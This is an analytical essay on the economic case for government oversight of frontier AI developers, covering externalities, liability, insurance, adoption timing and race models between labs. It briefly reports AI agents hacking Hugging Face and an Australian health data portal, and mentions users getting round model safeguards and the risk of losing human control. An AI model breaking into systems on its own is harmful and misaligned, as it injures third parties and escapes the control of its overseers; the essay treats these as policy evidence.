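# The case for government oversight of frontier AI: market failure, competition between developers and unequal information

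## What the argument says and why the speed of deployment matters

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training one takes so much computing power and scarce expertise that only a handful of companies attempt it. In the United States, the main frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Several bills before Congress would make these companies answer to a public supervisor, but none had become law as of November 2026, according to *United States*, a survey of the emerging rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The economic case for supervision is that companies following their own interest will spend too little on safety, and that government can help correct this.

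Developers already face some restraint from self-regulation, the rules that companies write for themselves and may change. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. No law compels them to honour it, though the White House reported in December that they had agreed to hire an external safety auditor by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). General law, which binds every business, restrains developers more. It includes tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured), consumer protection and contract law, and it mostly operates after someone has suffered harm. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that many harmful uses of AI, from impersonation to cyberattacks, are already illegal. But if the US Department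 of Commerce learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, they wrote, it was unclear what the government could do to stop the release.

Government oversight means legally binding supervision specifically of AI developers. It can be as light as a duty to report accidents or as strict as requiring approval before release, which the US Federal Aviation Administration does for new aircraft. Testing by officials at a developer's invitation does not count, because the developer can withdraw the invitation.

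### The argument in six premises

1. Frontier AI can cause serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control.
2. Developers bear only part of the cost of that harm.
3. Competition penalises caution, because a developer that stops to test may lose ground to one that does not.
4. Outsiders, among them customers, insurers, courts and officials, cannot see enough of what developers know to correct this.
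5. Voluntary restraint does not fill the gap.
6. Some feasible form of public oversight would do better than none.

If all six hold, governments have a reason to supervise developers by law. This conclusion does not specify any particular rule, so someone could accept it and still oppose every bill now before Congress.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together describe a market failure, in which companies that each follow their own interest produce a worse result for society than is attainable. An outcome can hurt some people without being a market failure. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator suffers a real loss, but her former clients gain from the lower price, and society as a whole may well be better off. A government might still want to help her for reasons of fairness, but that is a separate argument. To show a market failure, one has to identify gains that the market misses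 and some other arrangement would capture.

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million and lowers the expected cost of accidents by $40 million, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the developer. Running the test would leave the developer $5 million worse off, so it skips the test and society loses a net gain of $30 million, which is a market failure. Now suppose a law requires the test but also causes $35 million of delay, paperwork and pointless testing of harmless systems. Society ends up $5 million worse off than with no law, because the government's failure is larger than the market's. The argument therefore needs premise 6. The word "attainable" in the definition covers whatever an ideal arrangement could achieve, while premise 6 concerns rules that a real legislature could pass and a real agency, with limited staff and knowledge, could enforce.

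The argument depends on some premises more than others. If frontier AI could not cause serious harm, a safety regulator would have little to do. The premises about competition and about who bears the harm can partly substitute for each other, since even a monopolist would underspend on safety if other people bore the harm from its accidents. The premise that outsiders know too little applies to regulators too. It therefore supports rules that force developers to disclose what they know, but weakens the case for rules that only a well-informed official could write.

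Most objections target only one premise. President Trump denied the first when he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* People who trust the courts dispute the second, because a developer that expects to pay damages already has a reason to be careful. Anderljung and Korinek doubted that existing law goes far enough and thought new legislation would probably be needed to hold companies liable for reckless releases. One objection to the third is that business customers avoid unreliable products, so competition rewards at least some kinds of safety. One objection to the fourth is that developers publish test results and let some outside researchers examine their models. Defenders of the White House accord reject the fifth.

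The most politically influential objections concern premise 6. Rules may slow useful innovation, protect large companies from small ones, give China an advantage, or give governments a power that they abuse. A critic can raise any of these objections while accepting all the other premises, so evidence of danger, however strong, does not answer them.

### Where the argument comes from and who accepts it

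Much of the current debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published in July 2023 by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI more narrowly than current usage does, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledged that this definition has a drawback, because someone has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules cover it. Some of them preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capability alone.

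Their case rested on three technical problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, during training or after release, and no one can test every task a general-purpose model might perform. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because determined users keep finding ways around them. Capabilities also spread quickly, through publication, imitation or theft, to people regulators can't reach. They concluded that rules for particular uses, such as medicine or policing, would come too late, and that supervision had to begin while a model was still in development. They proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences.

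The authors warned in the paper's introduction of "excessive negative externalities", meaning costs that fall on people outside the transaction, but they wrote far more about the technical problems than about companies' incentives. Anderljung and Korinek discussed incentives at greater length six months later. They argued that self-regulation becomes less adequate as developers multiply and competitive pressure grows, and that companies with large sums to recoup have strong reasons to release models widely even without adequate safeguards.

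The first premise was a forecast in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have the dangerous capabilities that concerned them. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate. They also warned that their proposals could lead to lost innovation, concentration of power, abuse by governments and regulatory capture (regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies). Critics of premise 6 have therefore relied partly on risks that its proponents had listed themselves.

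Since then more people have come to accept the argument, partly because OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, devoted much of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to principles for binding legislation. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI had already argued in September that international standards would help to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. That argument comes close to conceding premise 3. The company is less committed to premise 5. Altman welcomed a federal framework that month but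 said, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that developers need not wait for legislation before acting.

Support in Congress comes mainly from Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, but also from some Republicans. There is some public support too. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", though a respondent could think that and still expect government to make things worse.

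Trump remains the most powerful opponent. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market. The conservative commentator Eva Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Other critics think supervision is too weak a remedy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar does not dispute the claims about danger, but he disagrees with Amodei about how to respond to them. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

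### How fast deployment moves, and two ways to read it

OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release in November 2022. By September 2026 more than a billion people regularly used OpenAI's products, by the company's own count, which an executive gives in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Investors have moved quickly too, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 as the largest initial offering in history. Amodei says in the same report that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a developer with the best model can expect a rival to match it within that time. Even in the month when Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, it released two new frontier models, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх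 от загуба на контрол*.

Legislation moves more slowly than frontier AI development. In July 2023 the leading developers made a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, they intended to keep these until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, some states have such laws but the federal government does not. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Republican Jay Obernolte, one of the package's sponsors, called the process "frustratingly slow". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that under the strictest of the current proposals, emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures only after 18 months. If Congress passed that bill in January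 2027, most of its duties would begin in July 2028, by which time the leading developer would probably have changed several times.

These figures can be read in the companies' favour. A billion people would not keep returning to a product they found useless, and every month of delay would have deprived them of some benefit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI also argued that a gradual series of releases gives the public and lawmakers time to understand the technology while the stakes are still low, whereas a developer that held everything back would eventually confront society with one large jump. Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this argument, agreeing that releasing models to successive groups of users had been a key way to discover what the models could and could not do.

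On another reading, speed matters because it leaves less time to find mistakes. After researchers gained wide access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, nine months passed before anyone showed how much its performance improved when a user simply asked it to think step by step. If a dangerous ability went unnoticed for that long today, rivals would have matched the model by the time anyone discovered the problem, and its developer might have replaced it.

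The exposure from an undiscovered fault is roughly the number of users multiplied by the time until someone finds it. If a system grows from 100 million users to a billion, exposure stays level only if discovery becomes ten times faster, so a fault that would have taken nine months to find must be found in about four weeks. More users do find ordinary faults sooner, but there is less reason to expect a tenfold speed-up for rare or deliberately concealed misuse.

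Whether a developer can undo the error also matters. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A product's popularity shows that its users benefit, but it is not evidence about premise 2, which concerns harm to people who may never have used the product. The public also learns nothing from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a system inside the company before or without release.

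Speed also makes regulation harder. A rule that Congress writes for the models of 2026 may fit those of 2028 badly, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature action could write early misunderstandings into law. They wanted governments to invest first in standards and testing methods, and to update requirements regularly with technical advice. This requires officials who can follow the technology nearly as closely as the companies do.

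## Costs that fall on people outside the company

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river, where people who fish downstream bear part of the cost of production. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, treat this as an easy case because a government can tax the pollution. They argue that when a technology changes as fast as AI, regulators should first specify which market failure they mean and why market incentives make it worse. Premise 2, that developers bear only part of the cost of the harm they cause, is a claim about an externality, and how far it holds depends on who is harmed.

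### Customers and strangers

A customer can sue a developer for breach of contract or stop buying from it, but a third party can do neither. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. He expects market pressure to do much more to prevent product accidents, because safety is part of what customers pay for.

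An AI coding tool might introduce a bug that shuts down the systems of the company that bought it. If buyers can judge this risk in advance, they will pay less for an unreliable tool, so the developer loses money even before anything goes wrong. Trout gives the example of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which slow the adoption of AI in core financial work. A developer that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its competitors.

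Buyers of AI services are only partly protected, because they often can't judge the risk and their contracts often limit what they can recover. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services whose terms cap the provider's liability. Many of their users turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, which also makes it hard for them to sue. Anthropic's contracts have such caps too, but the company told investors before its stock market debut that the caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Still, a large business customer can negotiate better terms or go elsewhere, so harm to customers is, on its own, only a weak argument for a safety regulator.

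Suppose that a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, or that an AI agent does so on its own. The hospital never bought anything from the developer, so it could not negotiate a discount for accepting the risk and cannot cancel a subscription in response. The developer's paying customers may not even notice the attack, and some may prefer a model with weaker safeguards because it refuses fewer of their requests. The hospital can still sue, so how much of the cost the developer bears depends mostly on the law. Two examples of harm to outsiders are the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and their breach of an Australian health data portal, which the Free Press Journal also mentions.

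A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would hurt customers and strangers alike. A subscriber who worries that the model could help a terrorist make a pathogen might consider cancelling in protest, but she would lose a useful product and hardly change her own risk of infection, because the terrorist could still use the model. A million subscribers could reason this way and keep paying, even if all of them would prefer a safer model. Most of the victims would probably live in other countries, and many would die before any court heard a case.

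### A safety test that the company skips

Suppose a safety test costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If the accident happened, the company would pay at most $2 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

The test lowers society's expected loss by 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, but lowers the company's own expected loss by only 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million. Because the test costs $20 million, running it would leave the company $10 million worse off, so the company skips it and society forgoes a net gain of $30 million. Even a careful, honest finance director would make this choice if they counted only the company's money.

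If the company were liable for the whole $10 billion and could pay it, the test would be worth $50 million to the company as well. It would spend the $20 million, and the market failure would disappear. No official would have to order the test or even know that it existed. If the test cost $60 million instead, the company would skip it, which would also be the right decision for society.

The company does not have to bear the full loss for this test to be worth running. It breaks even if it bears $4 billion, since 0.5% of $4 billion is $20 million, the cost of the test. If courts made developers pay 40% of the harm they cause, the company would have just enough reason to run this test, but not one that cost $30 million.

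### Liability as the rival remedy

Opponents of a new regulator can therefore accept premise 2 and answer that courts should fix the problem. Some economists support them. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans modelled two competing paths for a technology whose harms are uncertain and found that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Bryan and Teodoridis draw the same conclusion from the wider theoretical literature, and would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. A regulator may know less than the company about which line of research will prove dangerous. Liability leaves that judgment to the company and makes it pay for the harm if it is wrong. Bryan and Teodoridis add that liability can also be too strong, because a developer that pays for the harm but collects only part of the benefit will innovate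 too little.

Liability works in the safety-test example because the company is certain to owe the money and able to pay it, but neither is guaranteed in practice.

The best-known difficulty is the judgment-proof problem. A company that cannot pay for all the damage it might cause has no financial reason to care about the part it cannot pay for. If the company in the example has only $2 billion when the accident leaves it owing $10 billion, it will go bankrupt, so the test is again worth only $10 million to it. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect.

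Causation is also hard to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains why a negligence claim against a developer may fail. The victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable, but the actions of an autonomous AI agent may be hard to predict. If a user got round the model's safeguards, the developer can also argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow that defence only against sophisticated attempts, so that developers could not benefit from weak safeguards. It also mentions a formula, used by some scholars, under which a company is negligent if the burden of preventing a harm is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. By that formula, skipping the $20 million test would be negligent, because the test would have saved an expected $50 million. But a court could reach that verdict only if it learned that the test existed and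 roughly what it would have achieved.

If victims of the $10 billion accident had a 30% chance of winning, the company would expect to pay $3 billion, and the test would be worth $15 million to it. Courts could in principle correct for this by awarding victims who win more than three times the damage, but the company would then need $33 billion to pay, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the company was careless. They would still have to show that this developer's model caused the harm, which may be impossible if a terrorist used several models and library books.

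Courts cannot remedy some losses, because money cannot compensate people who have died and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Other losses are spread so widely that no single victim has a reason to sue. Trout expects that developers would rarely be liable for harms that emerge from interactions among many AI agents, because no one could attribute the damage to a particular company.

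These difficulties matter least for the faulty business tool, where a contract names the parties and the loss is mostly money. They are serious for the cyberattack, and all of them apply to the pandemic.

### Are the major developers judgment-proof?

Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main distortion in the industry, as he had argued in earlier work, but he found little evidence of it among the major AI developers. He asked whether each company could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they clearly could. His summary is more confident than his analysis, however, because he was less sure about the start-ups. On figures from mid-2025, he thought it plausible that $20 billion would bankrupt many of them, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, unless investors rescued them.

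The start-ups have since become much richer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in autumn 2026. It could now pay $20 billion, but it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If it went bankrupt, the suppliers of that computing power might compete with accident victims for whatever was left.

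The largest developers could pay for accidents of up to $20 billion, so a law that made them liable would give them a real reason to be careful. This weakens a common version of the argument for oversight, that developers can ignore the courts because they would go bankrupt anyway. Someone who supports oversight mainly because of accidents of that size has to explain why better liability law would not be enough, based on the difficulty of proving what caused the harm or on the other market failures.

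But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, and everything Anthropic had on hand would cover 1.3% of them. No developer could pay damages that large. The finding therefore narrows the case for oversight to larger or harder-to-prove harms, the same harms on which Anderljung and colleagues had based it in 2023.

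Trout also doubts that assets explain much of how developers behave. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He attributes more of the neglect of rare disasters to rivalry between developers, overconfident founders and the economics of safety research.

### What insurance can add

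Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for companies that cannot pay. If the law required the company with $2 billion to insure the other $8 billion of a possible $10 billion loss, a fair premium would be 1% of $8 billion, or $80 million, without the test and $40 million with it. The company would save $40 million in premiums and $10 million in its own expected losses, so the test would again be worth the full $50 million. The premium will fall only if the insurer can check that the company ran the test. The cover also has to be compulsory, because a company has little reason to insure against a bill it would never have to pay in full.

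Besides setting a price, an insurer can refuse cover to a company that lacks basic precautions, and it can pay for research. In Trout's best example, American motor insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and develops safer designs. Competing manufacturers had less reason to do this together. Insurance can also make matters worse. A company that no longer bears its own losses may take less care (moral hazard), and Trout describes insurers that underpriced risks to win business.

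AI developers currently have little insurance against large accidents. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, after insurers declined to offer broader cover. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves many of the worst scenarios uninsured.

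Trout proposes that the law should require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. He works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and could benefit from such a law, although it did not fund the research. The proposal depends on a legal duty that someone would have to enforce, so it would count as government oversight in the sense used here, although it is sometimes presented as a market alternative to regulation. It would cover losses only up to the limit of what insurers can pay, so the trillion-dollar cases would need some other policy.

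### Why developers undersupply safety research

Liability does even less to encourage safety research, because the externality of such research is a benefit. Published research is close to a pure public good, meaning that many people can use it without using it up and its provider cannot easily withhold it from those who do not pay. Once a developer publishes a method for detecting that a model is deceiving its users, every other developer can apply it for free.

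Suppose a method for making models safer would cost $30 million to discover and would lower the expected harm from each of five developers' models by $10 million. The method is worth $50 million in all, but even if each developer is fully liable for its own accidents, the one that does the research saves only $10 million. Each developer therefore leaves the research to the others. If one of them did discover the method, it might keep it secret to gain an advantage, and the other four developers' models would stay as dangerous.

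Trout argues that AI safety research fits this pattern well. Most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether an idea will work, and the result is usually knowledge that others can copy. He concedes that much of this research pays for itself. Developers have worked hard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, because it makes products more useful as well as safer. Bryan and Teodoridis likewise expect that competition to sell better coding assistants may produce more controllable AI as a by-product. The shortage should therefore be worst in research on rare disasters, which does little to improve current products.

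There is little direct evidence of a shortage of safety research. Trout relies partly on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which he takes as a sign that research on catastrophes is what is being neglected. But researchers in many fields would probably like more research, and an opinion survey can't show how much would be worth the money. The theoretical argument is stronger, but it mainly supports public grants or joint funding, which a government could provide without supervising anyone.

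### When slower adoption is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should start using a technology that might turn out to be dangerous.

In one economic model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which counts as a disaster in the model, but nobody knows at first whether it will. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society learns by waiting. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. An example is a school system that cannot get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The damage grows with the technology's power, because a more capable system does more harm in the wrong hands.

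A planner who counts every cost and benefit should switch a sector as soon as

N − O > μλη × [ O / (ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g<sub>N</sub>) ]

This is their condition in the simple case where the two technologies would be equally productive at equal quality. N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the cost of being stuck, which is the value of all the old output given up plus the value of all future damage beyond what the new technology produces. δ is the damage as a multiple of output, g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

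If no disaster comes, the left side grows over time as the new technology pulls ahead, and μ shrinks. Every sector therefore switches eventually, starting with the least dangerous. In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and the expected time until it arrives is 20 years if one is coming. Half the sectors cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

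A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. When growth is faster, damage also grows faster in sectors that cannot stop using the technology. And if the technology will be enormously valuable for a very long time, waiting a few years to learn whether it is safe sacrifices little by comparison.

Companies in the model use the same condition but count only the part of δ that they bear themselves, so they switch too early. With the slower growth rate, a sector whose damages would be four times its output should wait about 40 years, but if companies bear half of those damages, they switch after about 29. Sectors can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which could then be among the first to adopt it.

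A tax equal to the expected damage that companies ignore would correct all this, but the government would have to know the right tax for every sector. A single tax rate would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The government could instead ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a time while allowing it elsewhere. The paper proves that some such ban always improves on doing nothing, provided that companies ignore part of the damage in every sector.

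The 40 years are not a forecast, because the 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and the paper stresses how uncertain all the values are. The results also depend on two assumptions that a critic could reasonably reject. First, the paradox about growth holds only if damages after a disaster exceed the technology's whole output. If they are smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although gradual adoption is still best. Second, the model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. OpenAI argues for gradual release on the grounds that people discover problems by using the product. If OpenAI is right, holding back adoption also slows learning, and the paper accepts that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors.

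The economic model also differs from frontier AI because its companies only choose whether to use a technology that already exists and improves on its own. It does not cover a developer's decision about whether to train the next system, and an accident during internal deployment could happen before any other company had adopted that system.

### Do developers already lose enough?

A developer that caused a disaster would lose customers, staff and investors even if no court ordered it to pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and Anthropic's own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Critics of premise 2 conclude that developers already have strong reason to be careful.

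They could be right in the safety-test example. If the accident cost the company $3 billion in lost business on top of the $2 billion in damages, the test would be worth $25 million to the company, which would run it without any new law.

A developer's loss in a catastrophe can be large and still be a small share of the total. Suppose a catastrophe costs $1 trillion and destroys a developer worth $200 billion. A precaution that cuts the chance of this by half a percentage point is worth $1 billion to the developer and $5 billion to society. The developer has good reason to buy every such precaution that costs less than $1 billion, and may look very careful for doing so, but it will refuse those that cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. Few tests are that expensive, but delay can be. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s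 IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so a delay that lost it a tenth of that revenue would cost about $1.6 billion.

A developer that cuts corners risks its rivals' reputations as well as its own, which widens the gap between the harm it can cause and the share it bears. It can also benefit from the trust that more careful companies have earned.

Human extinction looks like the hardest case for premise 2, since developers would die with everyone else and so have their own reason to avoid it. But people accept some risk of death for a large enough reward, and the head of a developer might accept a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to become immensely rich or to shape the future. That choice would impose the same risk on eight billion other people, most of whom would receive far less in return.

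Acemoglu and Lensman's model suggests that ignorance of the risks and companies' disregard for costs to others both matter. Their planner bears every cost and still moves slowly, purely because nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, and companies that ignore part of the cost move faster than the planner would. Some critics think the real problem is ignorance. They argue that developers would stop if they knew a system was dangerous, so society needs research into the risks. Ignorance also limits what liability can do. A developer that believes the $20 million test would cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points will value it at $5 million, and will skip it even if it expects to pay for the whole accident.

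## How competition between developers affects safety

The company that skipped the $20 million safety test did so because other people would bear most of the loss, and would have done so even without rivals. Premise 3, that competition penalises caution, describes a separate failure. Rivals can push each other into risks that none of them wants, even when a disaster would ruin them all.

### Ordinary competition and a race

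Competition usually serves buyers, and it can also reward safety, as the example of the faulty coding tool showed. A company that enters the market six months after the leader can still find buyers and learn from the leader's mistakes. It therefore has little to gain by rushing, and it may lose a lot of money if its product is faulty.

A race is a contest in which arriving first is worth much more than arriving second. Two drug companies seeking the same patent are in a race, because the loser may get nothing for its work. People who think frontier developers are in a race usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. The first company to build it might use it to speed up its own research and stay ahead permanently.

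Nobody knows whether the winner will gain that much more than its competitors. If Amodei is right that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, a company that loses first place can hope to regain it, which looks more like ordinary competition. But a developer that believes the next lead will be permanent has a reason to race now, even if it is wrong.

### A game between two labs

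A simple game shows how competition can lead developers to be less careful. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the probability of disaster is 2%. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time and the probability of disaster is 11%. If both go fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the probability of disaster is 20%.

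The table gives each lab's expected payoff. When both labs are careful, for example, each has half of a 98% chance of getting 100, so its expected payoff is 49.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 49 | 17.8 |
| Lab goes fast | 71.2 | 40 |

A lab facing a careful rival gets 71.2 by going fast and 49 by being careful, a gain of 22.2. If the rival goes fast, the lab gets 40 by going fast and 17.8 by being careful, which is also a gain of 22.2. Each lab therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 40 when they could have had 49. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though both labs know all the probabilities and would suffer from the disaster themselves. These figures do not include the extra danger to everyone else.

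If labs that go fast are always penalized, a penalty above 22.2 makes caution the better choice whatever the other lab does. With a penalty of 25, a lab that goes fast gets 46.2 against a careful rival and 15 against a fast one, while a careful lab still gets 49 and 17.8. Both labs are then careful, so neither incurs the penalty, and each is 9 better off than it was without the rule. If an inspector catches only half of the labs that go fast, the penalty must exceed 44.4. A promise between the labs to be careful would not work on its own, because each would still gain 22.2 by breaking it.

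The dilemma also depends on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. If the winner gets 55 and the runner-up 45, a lab that goes fast against a careful rival expects 47.2, less than the 49 it would expect if it were careful too. Against a fast rival, a lab expects 41.8 if it is careful and 40 if it goes fast. Both labs are therefore careful without any rule, even though the technology is as dangerous as before.

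The game proves that competition can have this effect, but its payoffs are invented. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing increases several risks, that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to do so. If so, racing may not benefit even a purely selfish lab.

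### Closer rivals and more rivals

The game has only two labs, and they are equally capable. Formal models relax both assumptions. An early and influential one is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager, describes and extends it. In the original model, each competitor starts with a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, and every unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The competitor with the highest performance always wins. Its technology then works with a probability equal to the safety it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

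Suppose two labs have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a lab's performance is its capability minus its safety level. If the weaker lab takes no precautions, its performance is 0.6, so the stronger one can have a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win. The probability of disaster is then a little over 70%. If the weaker lab's capability were 0.8, the stronger one would have to keep its safety level below 0.1 to win, and the probability would be over 90%. The larger a lab's lead, the more precautions it can take without losing. The danger also grows with enmity, meaning how much each lab minds losing to the other.

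Emery and colleagues point out that two of the model's assumptions are extreme: a tiny advantage guarantees victory, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. When they let luck play a part, cutting corners was rewarded less reliably, and the race became less dangerous for most parameter values. When they let the losers' systems cause disasters too, the danger grew, because laggards cut more corners than leaders and each competitor has a reason to leave the safety work to the others.

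*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models how the number of competing firms affects safety. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

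When more than a certain number of firms are racing to build AGI, they continue even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. A company can therefore compete to build a technology that it believes nobody should build. In an example with invented numbers, four firms are racing, and there is a 40% probability of a disaster in which every firm would lose 150, whether or not it had joined the race. A fifth firm expects to lose 60 if it stays out. If it joins, the probability of disaster rises to 42%, but the firm has a one-in-five chance of winning 100 if there is no disaster, so it expects to lose only 51.4. It therefore joins, although even a firm certain to finish first would expect to lose 5.

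In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. But they make it more dangerous once there are so many firms that AGI has a negative expected value. A limit on computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on the number of firms. Mergers could lower the risk in some circumstances, though they would also give the surviving firms more market power.

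Firms in this model can also gain from a credible commitment to caution. If one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work. A pledge that the firm could withdraw next month would not be convincing. Commitments have no such effect in the two-lab game, because each lab has only two speeds and the fast one is always better. Real companies can adjust their speed by degrees, so a rival's restraint may ease the pressure on them a little.

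### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between restraint by one lab and a common rule that limits every lab at once. In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate before the most dangerous models exist.

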